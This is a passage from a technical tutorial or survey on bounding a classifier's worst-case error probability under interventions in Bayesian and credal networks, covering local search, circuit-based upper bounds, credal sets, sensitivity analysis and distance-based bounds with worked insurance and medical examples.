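| Cautious drivers over 25: luxury | 0.103 |
| Risk-seeking drivers under 25: budget | 0.112 |
| Cautious drivers under 25: budget | 0.126 |

The threshold in this example is 0.1, so the auditor could stop after the second line, which already shows that the classifier fails. In the witness, everyone takes the class and all risk-seeking drivers over 25 switch to luxury cars. The completed search and the upper-bound pass both give 0.126, which proves that this is the exact worst case without enumerating the 64 deterministic interventions.

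The search always stops. After the first round, every changeable row is deterministic, and there are only finitely many deterministic interventions. Each further round either raises the probability or ends the search, so the search can never return to an earlier intervention. Wang and colleagues describe this as a game with one player for each row, in which every player's payoff is the probability of the event. A move that raises one player's payoff raises everyone's, so the game must reach a *Nash equilibrium*, a point where no player can gain by moving alone.

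Reaching that point can take exponentially many steps in theory, although Wang and colleagues saw nothing close to this in practice. The auditor can interrupt a long search and still have a valid lower bound. However, the published version runs its first round only if the event's original probability is above zero, so it immediately returns 0 for an event that is currently impossible, even if an intervention could make it possible. To study such an event, the auditor should start from another intervention.

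### When the search gets stuck

A point where no single change helps need not be the worst case. Suppose an applicant answers the same question on two forms, and both answers, $W_1$ and $W_2$, are open to intervention. If they differ, the insurer always investigates, and the bad event cannot happen:

| | $W_2=0$ | $W_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $W_1=0$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| $W_1=1$ | 0 | 0.9 |

A search that changes only one answer at a time stops immediately if it starts with both answers at 0, because changing either one lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0. It never tests changing both together, so it returns 0.5, although the worst case is 0.9.

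A different starting point can avoid this. If the original table sets $W_2=1$ for half of all applicants, then $W_1=1$ gives a probability of 0.45 and $W_1=0$ gives 0.25. The search therefore sets $W_1$ to 1, then $W_2$ to 1, and reaches 0.9. This works whenever $W_2$ is 1 for more than about 36% of applicants at the start. For smaller shares, a search that begins with $W_1$ stops at 0.5. The auditor can therefore benefit from running the search from several starting points and keeping the best witness.

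Decision theorists call the method *single policy updating*. *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation* (2013) describes it for a decision maker who wants to maximize expected utility with several policies. The procedure replaces one policy at a time with the best one given all the others, until no single replacement helps. *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams* (2019) traces the algorithm to Lauritzen and Nilsson in 2001 and notes that it generally finds only a local optimum. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011) shows that choosing the best combination of policies is NP-complete even if the diagram has at most one path between any two nodes and each variable has at most three values, which makes a better general method hard to find.

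If only one table may change, the search cannot get stuck, and a single round finds the exact worst case. Every complete case uses exactly one entry from that table, so entries from different rows are never multiplied together, and the best choice for one row does not depend on the others. With two or more tables, the best choice in one can depend on the choice in another, as in the example of the two forms.

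Wijk and colleagues start their search from the upper-bound pass, during which the program can record which branch was largest at each maximum. *On the Robustness of Most Probable Explanations* uses the same kind of record to recover the most probable case from a maximizer circuit. In the example of the two forms, the largest branches are $W_1=1$ and $W_2=1$, so the search would start at the true worst case.

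Sometimes the recorded choices contradict each other. In the warehouse example with $A$ first, one node uses $W=1$ and the other uses $W=0$, although both represent the same row. Wijk and colleagues then pick one of the conflicting choices for each row and use the search to improve on it. Here, either choice leads to $W=0$ and a lower bound of 0.6. If there are no conflicts, the recorded choices form a real intervention that attains the upper bound, so the auditor has the exact worst case without searching. The bound may be loose where there is a conflict, because that row's best setting depends on something it is not supposed to depend on.

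### How close the bounds are in practice

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on classifiers for published networks. For false negatives in the three networks they discuss most, they found the following:

| Network | What may change | Before | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| insurance | make of car, cushioning | 0.0245 | 0.1181 | 0.1276 | 0.0095 |
| insurance | six variables | 0.0245 | 0.3275 | 0.3433 | 0.0158 |
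| insurance | make of car, cushioning (structural) | 0.0245 | 0.1181 | 0.1297 | 0.0116 |
| win95pts | two network variables | 0.2106 | 0.2111 | 0.2111 | 0 |
| win95pts | nine variables | 0.2106 | 0.2163 | 0.2191 | 0.0028 |
| hepar2 | alcoholism | 0.0367 | 0.09445 | 0.09445 | 0 |
| hepar2 | second set (see below) | 0.0367 | 0.09585 | 0.09585 | 0 |
| hepar2 | seven variables (structural) | 0.0367 | 0.1029 | 0.1029 | 0 |

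(The printed list for the second hepar2 set again contains only alcoholism, but the results differ, so one of the lists must be wrong.)

The set of six insurance variables has 248 parameters and about $10^{36}$ deterministic interventions. The variables are the driver's social and economic status, risk aversion and mileage, the car's make and cushioning, and theft. Each bound took at most a few seconds to compute, and together they place the worst case between 0.3275 and 0.3433, a gap of 0.0158. An auditor could issue a certificate at a threshold of 0.35 and would have to refuse one at 0.32. Only thresholds between the two bounds would remain undecided.

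The size of the gap between the bounds is unrelated to how much damage an intervention can do. The insurer's gap is narrow, but its lower bound comes from a concrete intervention that raises false negatives from 2.5% of cases to nearly 33%. On win95pts, changing nine variables that describe a computer's printing setup adds barely one percentage point.

The results for false positives and for other networks are more mixed. On the child network, which models a disease in newborns, the gap between the bounds for false positives reached 0.0307 (0.2762 to 0.3069). The gap was 0.0292 for interventions on three other variables, the reported oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, which are all inputs to the classifier. The diagnosis that the classifier predicts is a root of the network, so if the circuit splits on it first, the upper bound allows for readings that react directly to the true diagnosis.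 Real interventions in this set can only make the readings depend on their own parents, as in the warehouse example.

A small gap can also be large relative to the bounds. For andes, the largest network, the gaps for false negatives were 0.0011 and 0.0013, but the upper bounds were 1.8 and 1.9 times the lower ones. In both cases, the lower bound was 0.0014, the probability before any intervention, so the search found no intervention that increased it. An auditor with a threshold of 0.002 could not tell from these bounds whether the classifier meets it. For false positives, both bounds were 0, which proves that no intervention in either set can cause one.

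### What a gap does and does not reveal

The true worst case lies between the two bounds, so neither can be off by more than the gap. If the gap is zero, both are exact. But a gap alone does not show which bound is inexact. In the warehouse example with $A$ first, the bounds are 0.6 and 1.0, and the lower bound is exact. In the example of the two forms, a search that starts with both answers at 0 also leaves a gap of 0.4, with bounds of 0.5 and 0.9, but there the upper bound is exact.

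An auditor can sometimes work out which bound is inexact. One of the win95pts sets contains a single variable, whether the printing problem is repeatable. For this set, Wang and colleagues report a lower bound of 0.2972 and an upper bound of 0.2985 for false negatives. With only one changeable table, a completed search finds the exact worst case, so the upper bound must be 0.0013 too high.

For the insurance network's structural set, by contrast, the lower bound may be the loose one. This set allows the make of car and the cushioning to depend on many more variables than in the original network, yet the lower bound is 0.1181 with or without the added arrows. If the circuit's order put only the permitted parents above each of the two variables, the upper bound of 0.1297 is exact, for the same reason that 1.0 is exact for a smuggler with a tip-off. The lower bound found by the search would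 then be 0.0116 below the true worst case.

A small gap for one intervention set does not guarantee a small gap for another. The three hepar2 gaps are zero to the precision reported, but when Wijk and colleagues allowed every table entry in that network to change by up to 0.1, the average gap over 100 queries was 0.092. The gap also does not measure the quality of the causal model. Both bounds use the same arrows and the same unchanged tables, so a wrong arrow can move both in the same direction and leave the gap just as small.

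If the threshold falls between the two bounds, an auditor can try to narrow the gap by splitting the intervention set. Park and Darwiche use such a method, *branch and bound*, to solve MAP problems exactly. It fixes one choice at a time, recomputes the upper bound for what remains, and drops every branch that cannot beat the best solution found so far. It solved some networks that were far too hard for methods that rely on the network's structure alone.

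To fix a choice in the worst-case problem, we put definite zeros and ones in one row and add instead of maximizing at that row's nodes. In the warehouse example with $A$ first, suppose the threshold is 0.7. The first pass gives an upper bound of 1.0, and the best witness reaches 0.6, so the check is undecided. Fixing $W=0$ lowers the bound to 0.6, and fixing $W=1$ lowers it to 0.4. These two cases cover every deterministic intervention, and both bounds are below 0.7, so the auditor can issue the certificate.

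Larger problems may need many such splits. Fixing 20 yes-or-no rows creates about a million combinations, and each needs its own pass through the circuit unless the auditor can drop it early. The conflicts recorded during the first pass suggest which rows to fix first, because fixing a row without conflicts doesn't remove any of the contradictions that make the bound loose.

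## Bounds when the probabilities are only partly known

Wang and colleagues assume that each table in the causal model is either exactly right or could contain any values. Most real tables fall in between, because people estimate them from a limited number of records.

In the three-variable network of drivers, classes and accidents, suppose that attendance at the class may change freely and the other tables stay as they are. The worst-case false-negative probability is 15%, which is low enough for a certificate at a threshold of 16%. But the insurer estimated the other tables too. If risk-seeking drivers really make up 45% of all drivers instead of 40%, and the two accident probabilities are 0.33 and 0.06 instead of 0.30 and 0.05, the worst case is

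$$0.45\times0.33+0.55\times0.06=0.1815,$$

and the certificate is wrong. Letting these tables vary freely as well would be useless, because the model would then allow every driver to have an accident.

Wijk and colleagues extend the method to tables that the auditor knows only within limits.

### Credal sets and credal networks

In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". When asked for a number, they could only say the probability was between 0.2 and 0.8. Mauá and Cozman (2021), in *30 Years of Credal Networks*, use this case to explain why a model may need ranges instead of single probabilities.

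A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions, such as all those that give an attack a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. A *credal network* has the same graph as a Bayesian network but a credal set in place of each row of each table. Writing $\mathcal C_{V\mid u}$ for the set that belongs to variable $V$ when its parents have the values $u$, the network allows every choice of tables in

$$\mathcal C=\prod_{V,\,u}\mathcal C_{V\mid u}.$$

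The product means that the choice for one row places no limits on any other row. Error margins and interventions both fit this definition:

| What the auditor knows about a row | Credal set |
|---|---|
| The exact probabilities | One distribution |
| An estimate with an error margin | All distributions within the margin |
| Nothing, because an intervention may change it | All distributions |

A parametric intervention set is therefore a credal network that uses only the first and last lines of this table. For a structural intervention, the auditor adds the new arrows and then builds the credal network in the same way. Rows of the same conditional probability table can also have different margins, which is useful if some combinations of parents' values are rare in the data.

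Separate sets of probabilities for each row of a table cannot express knowledge that links the rows. *Credal Networks* (Cozman and Mauá, 2020) describes a model of where cancer patients die, for which experts estimated that ongoing treatment reduces the probability of open communication by 40% compared with discontinued treatment. This estimate links two rows of one table. An auditor can ignore the link and give each row its own interval. The bound stays valid, but it may be higher than necessary.

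As with free tables, the worst case lies at the corners of the credal sets. For a yes-or-no variable whose probability is given as an interval, these are the interval's two ends. The problem is in the same class as MAP inference, NP<sup>PP</sup>, and Cozman and Mauá note that it remains NP-complete for tree-like networks. Multilinear programming, one exact approach, handles a few dozen variables at most. Some special cases are easy, such as the binary trees in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020), where a bottom-up recursion finds the exact maximum.

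### A small maximization at each node

Wijk and colleagues use the rearranged circuit from the proof of the upper bound, in which each sum node's weights are one row of a table. The program finds the right row for a node by collecting the parents' values that appear in the table entries below that node.

A circuit with weights on the branches of its sum nodes is a *sum-product network*. If each sum node's weights may vary within their own credal set, it is a *credal sum-product network*, which Mauá and three colleagues proposed in 2017. According to *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks* (2019), they wanted to analyze how robust the classifications of a learned sum-product network are. The weights of such a network need not correspond to any table, but those in the circuits of Wijk and colleagues do, so the auditor can copy the credal sets directly from the causal model.

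The same row can appear at several nodes, and in the causal model all its copies must be equal. Wijk and colleagues drop this requirement, a step they call *constraint relaxation*. Relaxation keeps every choice of tables that the causal model allows and adds others, so the maximum over the relaxed circuit is an upper bound on the worst-case event probability.

Without the requirement, the program can treat each node separately. It works from the leaves to the root, and at a sum node whose children have the values $c_1,\dots,c_k$ it solves

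$$\max_{w\in\mathcal C_{V\mid u}}\;\sum_j w_j\,c_j.$$

This is an ordinary weighted sum if the credal set contains a single distribution, and the largest $c_j$ if it contains all distributions. The one-pass bound of Wang and colleagues is the special case in which every node's credal set is one of these two types.

For intervals, the program can first give each value its lower limit and then distribute the remaining probability, starting with the value that has the largest $c_j$ and filling each value up to its upper limit. An example from Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, shows how this works. Somebody draws a ball from an urn and flips a coin that depends on the ball's color:

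| | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of balls | 0.06–0.33 | 0.10–0.42 | 0.15–0.32 | 0.25–0.58 |
| Probability of heads | 0.8–0.9 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.2–0.3 |

To find the highest probability of heads, set every coin to its upper limit. The lower limits of the shares add up to 0.56, which leaves 0.44 to distribute. Red takes 0.27 and is then full, and green takes the other 0.17:

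$$0.33\times0.9+0.27\times0.7+0.15\times0.5+0.25\times0.3=0.636.$$

Another common credal set is *ε-contamination*, which mixes the estimated distribution with a share $\varepsilon$ of any other distribution. The maximum at a node is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\sum_j w_j c_j+\varepsilon\max_j c_j.$$

This suits an auditor who thinks most drivers will behave as before but up to one in five might do anything. If 10% of risk-seeking drivers take the class now, the set with $\varepsilon=0.2$ allows at most 28%.

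In either case, one pass takes time proportional to the size of the circuit multiplied by the time for a single node.

### The treatment example

Wijk and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional disease that has three strains, of which only strain 3 is severe enough to need an expensive treatment. Doctors cannot observe the strain and know only whether the patient has symptoms and whether a test was positive. Under the decision rule, patients get the treatment if they have symptoms and a positive test, or no symptoms and a negative test.

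| | Strain 1 | Strain 2 | Strain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | any | any | at most 0.1 |
| Probability of a positive test | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Probability of symptoms | 0.1–0.3 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.4–0.8 |

The mix of strains can differ between regions, so the credal set for the mix is broad. The test is well understood and has exact probabilities. The symptom rates are estimated from limited data, so they have margins of error.

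The bad event is that a patient with strain 3 goes untreated, which happens when symptoms and test disagree. Let $v$ be the symptom rate for strain 3. The test is positive half the time regardless of symptoms, so the probability of disagreement is

$$0.5\,(1-v)+0.5\,v=0.5$$

for every $v$. At most 10% of patients have strain 3, so the exact worst case is 0.05.

Wijk and colleagues compile the circuit in the order strain, test, symptoms. Strain 3 then has two nodes for symptoms, one for each test result. After a positive test, a patient goes untreated if there are no symptoms, so the program picks the lowest symptom rate, 0.4. After a negative test, a patient goes untreated if there are symptoms, so it picks the highest rate, 0.8. The bound is

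$$0.1\times(0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.8)=0.07.$$

Both nodes represent the same row, and no real symptom rate can be 0.4 and 0.8 at once.

With the order strain, symptoms, test, strain 3 has only one symptom node. Whichever branch the program follows, the test disagrees with probability 0.5, so the choice of $v$ makes no difference and the bound is 0.05. If the threshold is 0.06, the auditor can issue a certificate with this order but not with the other.

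The excess depends on the event as well as the order. For the opposite mistake, in which a patient with strain 1 or 2 gets the treatment, the exact worst case is 0.32, and compiling the test before the symptoms gives 0.33. For these strains the test nearly always gives the same result, so the second copy of the row has a weight of only 5% and cannot add much.

(The rule itself is a poor one. It leaves half of all patients with strain 3 untreated, and the false-negative probability is low only because strain 3 is rare.)

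### Where the excess comes from

The value 0.07 is the exact worst case for a model that adds an arrow from the test to the symptoms. In that model, the symptom rate for strain 3 must still lie between 0.4 and 0.8, but it could be 0.4 among patients who test positive and 0.8 among those who test negative.

The same explanation applies to the bound of 1.0 in the warehouse example, and Wijk and colleagues prove that this explanation holds for every credal network. They define a *structural enrichment* as a credal network with added arrows in which each variable keeps its old credal set for every value of its new parents. The *maximal* enrichment for a given order of the variables adds an arrow from every variable to every later one. By their theorem, the upper bound equals the exact worst case of the maximal enrichment.

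The proof expands the circuit into a tree, which is the enriched network written out case by case. One circuit node may become many tree nodes, each with its own history of earlier values. But a different history only multiplies the values of all the node's children by a common factor, so the same weights are best for every history and the maximum stays the same.

An auditor can use the theorem to choose which orders to try. An added arrow does no harm if it points to a variable whose table is exact, because that table cannot vary with the new parent. In the order strain, symptoms, test, the added arrow points from the symptoms to the test, whose table is exact, so this order gives the exact answer. Uncertain variables should come early and well-known ones late, as far as the existing arrows permit.

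Sometimes no order gives the exact worst case. Suppose the test's probability for strain 3 is also uncertain, from 0.4 to 0.6. The exact worst case rises to 0.056, but compiling the test first gives 0.072 and compiling the symptoms first gives 0.060. Splitting the intervention set, as before, solves this. With the symptoms first, fixing the test's probability at 0.4 gives 0.056, and fixing it at 0.6 gives 0.052. Since the worst case lies at one end of the interval, the larger value is exact. For future work, Wijk and colleagues suggest instead restoring some of the dropped equality requirements, which would make the computation harder.

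### How tight the bounds are in tests

In their experiments, Wijk and colleagues computed the upper bound once with a single order and once as the lowest result from 30 orders. They computed the lower bound with the search described earlier, starting from the choices recorded in the upper-bound pass. In the treatment example, the candidate symptom rates for strain 3 are 0.4 and 0.8, and both give 0.05.

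They compared the results with an exact method and with ApproxLP, an approximate method that Cozman and Mauá list as the best performing of its kind. ApproxLP fixes all tables but one, optimizes that one with a linear program, and repeats this for the others until nothing improves. It therefore also produces a lower bound on the worst case.

Most of the tests used CREPO, a public collection of 960 queries on 377 small and medium-sized credal networks. The exact method solved 768 of the queries and ran out of memory, at 16 GB, on the other 192. The last test used hepar2, the network about liver disease, with 70 variables, 100 random queries and a margin of 0.1 on every parameter. The table gives average differences from the exact answer where there is one, and otherwise from the best upper bound:

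| Queries | ApproxLP | Their lower bound | Upper bound, one order | Upper bound, best of 30 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREPO, exact answer available | −0.0523 | −0.0432 | +0.0018 | +0.0015 |
| CREPO, no exact answer | −0.0529 | −0.0742 | +0.0220 | 0 |
| hepar2 | out of memory | −0.0917 | 0 | not reported |

Where exact answers exist, the single-order bound is on average only 0.0018 too high. Computing it took 2 milliseconds per query after 6 milliseconds of compilation, compared with 626 milliseconds for the exact method.

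On the harder queries, trying 30 orders lowered the bound by 0.022 on average, so the single-order bound must be too high by at least that much. This is about 12 times the average excess of 0.0018 on the easier queries, which an exact method could solve. An auditor would need the bound mainly for the harder ones. The CREPO queries also contain no classifier, because the competing methods do not support decision functions.

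Only the hepar2 test included a decision function. Compilation took 287 seconds, the upper bound 4 seconds and the search for a lower bound 429 seconds. The average gap of 0.0917 would leave many thresholds undecided. The gap is partly due to the margin, which Wijk and colleagues chose themselves because they found no published credal sets for hepar2 apart from the earlier intervention sets. With that margin, a symptom with a probability of 0.02 could have a probability of 0.12. An auditor with good data would use narrower intervals and could expect a smaller gap, but no published test shows how much smaller.

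### Newer methods for credal inference

Research since 2022 has faced the same trade-off between speed and tightness. Sangalli and colleagues used *belief functions*, which can assign probability to a group of values, such as "red or blue", without dividing it within the group. They studied chains, networks in which each variable has only the previous one as its parent, and proved that a suitable version always gives conservative intervals. In long chains, these intervals were about 40% wider than the exact ones for yes-or-no variables and twice as wide for variables with five values. In the urn example, the lowest possible probability of heads is 0.328, and their two variants gave lower bounds of 0.253 and 0.286. They concluded that such intervals are often too wide to be practical outside specific settings.

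The circuit bound is exact for the last variable in a chain. The enrichment lets each variable react to the whole past, but once the previous variable is known, the best choice of a row depends only on what comes later, so the extra freedom does not loosen the bound. Chains are therefore too easy to show how the circuit method would perform on a harder network.

In *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) describe a programming language in which some coin flips have an unknown bias. A program compiles to a decision diagram, and the user can choose between three ways of computing bounds. Trying every combination of extreme biases for the $k$ unknown coins is exact but takes $2^k$ passes. Gradient descent is faster but can miss the true optimum, so it would give an auditor only a witness. Interval arithmetic needs a single pass and gives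 safe but loose bounds.

One of their examples shows what happens when copies of the same unknown probability take different values. A fair coin decides between two branches. In the first, a coin of unknown bias chooses between R and G, and in the second, the same coin chooses between R and B. The scores are 0 for R, 10 for G and −10 for B. Since G and B are always equally likely, the expected score is 0. The single-pass method lets the second coin have a different bias in each branch, so it returns a range from −5 to 5.

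Their interval arithmetic has a second weakness: it doesn't require the probabilities of a variable's outcomes to add up to 1. In the treatment example, the upper limits for having and not having symptoms with strain 3 are 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 1.4. Wijk and colleagues avoid this error by requiring an actual probability distribution at each node.

*noDice* (2026), another language with unknown choices, turns a program into a Markov decision process, in which a *scheduler* picks an action in each state. Liell-Cock and Staton point out that noDice's unknown choices have no names, so a programmer cannot state that two of them must agree. An auditor needs to state this whenever two nodes represent the same row. *PeTeR* (Ciotinga, Dai and Choi, 2026) addresses a different task, making a probabilistic circuit more robust after training.

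### What separate intervals guarantee together

The bound holds if every true row lies in its credal set. The auditor therefore has to know where the intervals come from and how likely it is that all of them are right at once.

A common source is the *imprecise Dirichlet model*. If a value appears $n$ times in $N$ records, its interval is

$$\left[\frac{n}{N+s},\;\frac{n+s}{N+s}\right],$$

where $s$ is a small constant that acts like $s$ extra records with unknown values. With no records at all, the interval runs from 0 to 1, so the row becomes completely free. Cozman and Mauá give an example from a study of debris flows, where the probability of a soil type lies between 0.0988 and 0.1235. These figures match 8 cases out of 79 with $s=2$.

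Such an interval is not a confidence interval. For 8 cases out of 79, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.19 and is more than five times as wide. An auditor who used the narrower interval would leave out most of the sampling error.

Real 95% confidence intervals capture the true value in 95% of samples, but this rate applies to each parameter separately. If an auditor estimated all 1,008 parameters of INSURANCE with 95% intervals, about 50 intervals would miss on average, and the bound's assumption that every interval contains the true value would almost certainly be false. Even with three estimated parameters, as in the insurance calculation at the start of this section, the probability that all three intervals are right is about 86% if their errors are independent.

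The usual correction is to divide the permitted probability of error among the parameters. To be 95% confident that all 1,008 intervals are right, the auditor needs about 99.995% confidence in each. The upper bound then holds with at least 95% confidence, even if the errors are not independent, because the probability that at least one interval is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. With the normal approximation, the intervals become about twice as wide, and restoring their old width takes more than four times as much data.

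The correction only has to cover the tables that the auditor estimated. If a table may change in any way, its credal set contains every distribution, so it always includes the true one. For example, if the probabilities of attending the driving class may take any values, their table uses none of the permitted error.

The bound may still hold when an interval misses the true rate. It assumes that all the rows take their most harmful values together, so one rate slightly above its limit may be offset by others well below theirs. The bound may therefore hold without the correction, but the proof no longer establishes how confident the auditor can be in it.

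Confidence intervals also describe only the population that the records came from. In the treatment example, the range from 0.4 to 0.8 covers uncertainty about the symptom rate in the region where doctors collected the data. If strain 3 causes symptoms in 90% of patients somewhere else, perhaps because they are older, more records from the original region would narrow the interval without moving it closer to 0.9. The auditor has to widen the interval based on knowledge of the disease or add age to the causal model. Widening the interval cannot correct for an arrow missing from the graph.

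## Other ways to bound performance under change

Some methods don't need the causal graph that the circuit bounds depend on. Others use the same graph and tables but find how much the tables would have to change to alter a conclusion. Not all of these methods give a guarantee.

### Sensitivity analysis

*Sensitivity analysis* studies how a probability depends on the entries of a network's tables. People often use it while building a network to find out which entries matter. *The diameter of a stochastic matrix* (2024) points out that most methods need the whole graph and every table entry. The arrows must be causal if a changed entry represents a change in people's behavior, but not if the only question is whether an estimate is accurate enough.

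When a single entry changes, the probability of an event follows a straight line. A conditional probability is the quotient of two straight lines, and at most three constants determine it, according to *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012). In the three-variable network of drivers, classes and accidents, let $a$ be the share of risk-seeking drivers who take the class. The accident probability among drivers who took it is then

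$$\frac{0.12a+0.024}{0.4a+0.48}.$$

It is 7% now, at $a=0.10$, and would rise to 10% at $a=0.30$ and to 16% if every risk-seeking driver attended. These values are all below the insurer's 20% cut-off, so a refitted classifier would still label these drivers low risk.

If a row has more than two entries, raising one means lowering others, and the usual convention is to keep the ratios between the others fixed. Raising the first entry of the row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to 0.6 then gives (0.6, 0.24, 0.16). If every entry may move by 0.1, the worst row could be (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which this convention never produces.

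*Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012; originally from 2004) extends the method to several entries at once. Within one table, this takes little extra work, because a single computation gives the slopes for all the entries. In one example, a fire-alarm network, the probability of tampering is 2.87% given smoke and people leaving the building. No change to a single entry in the alarm's table can lower this to 1%, but changing several entries together can. Someone who varied one entry at a time might therefore conclude that the table is irrelevant.

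The same can happen with entries from different tables. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives an example in which two probabilities have little effect when varied separately but a large effect when varied together.

Chan and Darwiche also look for the smallest change that pushes a probability past a threshold, and measure its size by the change in log-odds. Suppose only the class table may change and false negatives must stay at or below 10%. The smallest change that reaches this limit multiplies both groups' odds of attending by about 12.8, which raises attendance to 59% for risk-seeking drivers and 98% for cautious ones. An auditor can therefore guarantee that any smaller change to the table keeps false negatives below 10%. The auditor doesn't have to choose an intervention set in advance, but someone still has to judge whether a factor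 of 12.8 is plausible.

### The cost of changing several tables

When the tables of two variables $X$ and $Y$ change together, their entries are multiplied with each other. With yes-or-no variables, and with $u$ and $v$ for the values of their parents, the probability of an event becomes

$$P(e)=C+\sum_u C_u\,\theta_{x\mid u}+\sum_v C_v\,\theta_{y\mid v}+\sum_{u,v}C_{u,v}\,\theta_{x\mid u}\,\theta_{y\mid v}.$$

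Chan and Darwiche find the constants $C_{u,v}$ by fixing each combination of values in the first table in turn and computing the slopes for the second. Each additional table multiplies the number of computations by its size. *The YODO algorithm* (2023) gives the number of constants as $2^{n+1}$ for a conditional probability with $n$ varying entries, which is about two million for 20 entries.

The six-variable intervention set for INSURANCE has tables with 4, 12, 24, 48, 80 and 80 entries. One pass can handle all the entries of one table, so the number of passes is roughly the product of the other five sizes, about 4.4 million. Wang and colleagues put it on the order of $10^7$. Their upper bound needs a single pass through a circuit about five times as large, so it is about a million times faster.

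The many passes also yield only the constants, so the auditor would still have to find the worst combination of entries. But a completed sensitivity analysis would give the exact worst case rather than an upper bound.

### Adding up separate effects

A cheaper method is to treat each table separately and add up the results. Wang and colleagues try this on the example with the two cars, using the formula

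$$\sum_{W}\sum_{u}\max_{w}\frac{\partial P(e)}{\partial\theta_{w\mid u}}.$$

The term for each table is the false-negative probability under the worst change to that table alone. The terms are 0.048 for the class and 0.038 for the car. Their sum, 0.086, is below the threshold of 0.1, so a classifier whose true worst case is 0.126 would pass under this estimate.

However, the figure of 0.048 does not follow from their tables. If everyone takes the class and nobody changes cars, the false-negative probability is 0.083, as calculated earlier. The figure for the car is correct. With 20% of risk-seeking and 80% of cautious drivers taking the class, it is

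$$0.5\,(0.3\times0.2\times0.40+0.7\times0.8\times0.01)+0.5\,(0.3\times0.2\times0.30+0.7\times0.8\times0.05)\approx0.038.$$

(Both calculations use equal age groups and 30% risk-seeking drivers, as before.)

The corrected sum is 0.120, which is above the threshold of 0.1, so the estimate would correctly reject the classifier. The example therefore does not show the failure that Wang and colleagues describe. Their broader point still holds because 0.120 is below the true worst case, so at a threshold of 0.125 the estimate would pass a classifier that fails.

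The formula can also give a result that is too high. It adds whole probabilities rather than changes, so it counts the starting probability once for every table. For two tables that have no effect on an event with a probability of 0.15, it would give 0.30. Adding only the changes to the starting value of 0.019 avoids this, but in the example it lowers the estimate to 0.101. This is 0.025 too low because no sum of separate effects includes the drivers who have to change both their car and their class attendance to get the low-risk label.

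### Dividing the parameter space into safe and unsafe regions

Newer tools can give guarantees for many tables at once. Salmani and Katoen (2021), in *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks*, replace uncertain table entries with symbols and turn the network into a *parametric Markov chain*, a random process that moves between states with partly unknown probabilities. The chain processes one variable per step, with parents before children. Its states record a variable's value only until the chain has processed all of that variable's children.

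In their example, a farmer uses a urine test and a blood test to find out whether a cow is pregnant. If both are negative, the probability of pregnancy is still about 45%, and the farmer wants better tests that reduce it to 20% or less. Let $p$ and $q$ be the false-negative rates of the two tests, currently 0.36 and 0.27. In this small network, the farmer's requirement amounts to

$$p\,q\le0.030.$$

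The farmer can lower $p$ to 0.11 or $q$ to 0.083. Two tests with false-negative rates of 17% each would also work, but a tool that changes one number at a time would not find this option.

In larger networks, the tool divides the possible values into boxes and computes an upper and a lower bound for each. It can classify the box with $p\le0.2$ and $q\le0.14$ as safe because the product is at most 0.028. A box with $p$ from 0.1 to 0.3 and $q$ from 0.05 to 0.2 contains both safe and unsafe values, so the tool can't classify it without dividing it further.

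The bounds come from *parameter lifting*, which drops the requirement that a symbol have the same value wherever it appears. This is essentially the relaxation that Wijk and colleagues use, so the bounds are also safe but sometimes loose. However, Salmani and Katoen allow the same unknown number to appear in several tables. An auditor can therefore state that two clinics' tests have the same unknown error rate, which separate credal sets cannot express.

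Salmani and Katoen report that their prototype handles several hundred parameters. To use it on a classifier, an auditor would have to add the prediction as another variable, with all the classifier's inputs as its parents. The chain's states would then have to record the value of every input until the chain reaches the prediction. With 16 yes-or-no inputs, a single step could have 65,536 states, and more if the states also had to record other variables.

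### Bounds based on distance

An auditor may not have a causal model that others would accept. Labeled records still show how often false negatives occur now, and a bound follows for any population that is similar enough. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the new distribution $P'$ is within a distance $\delta$ of the present one,

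$$P'(e)\le P(e)+\delta.$$

In the three-variable network, false negatives make up 3.6% of drivers, so they cannot exceed 13.6% if the distribution moves a distance of at most 0.10. If the auditor estimates the 3.6% from 10,000 independent records, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 1.2 percentage points to the bound at 95% confidence. The bound holds whether people change their behavior, accidents become more common or a new cause appears, as long as the total change stays within that distance.

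The distance is hard to choose. Making the class compulsory changes the attendance of 48% of drivers, so the distance is 0.48 and the bound is 51.6%, although the true figure is 15%. The bound is so high because it allows for any change of that size, including one that causes many more accidents. The causal model rules out such a change by keeping the accident table fixed. A certificate for distances up to 0.10 would not cover a compulsory class.

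Chan and Darwiche use a distance that depends on the ratios between old and new probabilities. For a distance $d$ and a current probability $p$, the new probability is at most

$$\frac{p\,e^{d}}{p\,(e^{d}-1)+1}.$$

If only one table changes and its variable has two values, $d$ is the largest change in log-odds in any row. Suppose attendance among risk-seeking drivers rises from 10% to 80%. Their odds of attending increase by a factor of 36, so $e^d=36$. The bound on false negatives is then 57%, while the true value is 12%.

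The bound is loose because it has to hold for every question about the network. It gives exactly 80% for the probability that a risk-seeking driver takes the class. If the class becomes compulsory, some cases that used to occur become impossible, so the distance becomes infinite and the bound rises to 100%.

### Shifting chosen mechanisms without a full model

In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022), Thams, Oberst and Sontag let the auditor choose which mechanisms may shift and describe each shift with a few numbers, without having to model everything else. The *robustness set* contains all shifts up to a chosen size.

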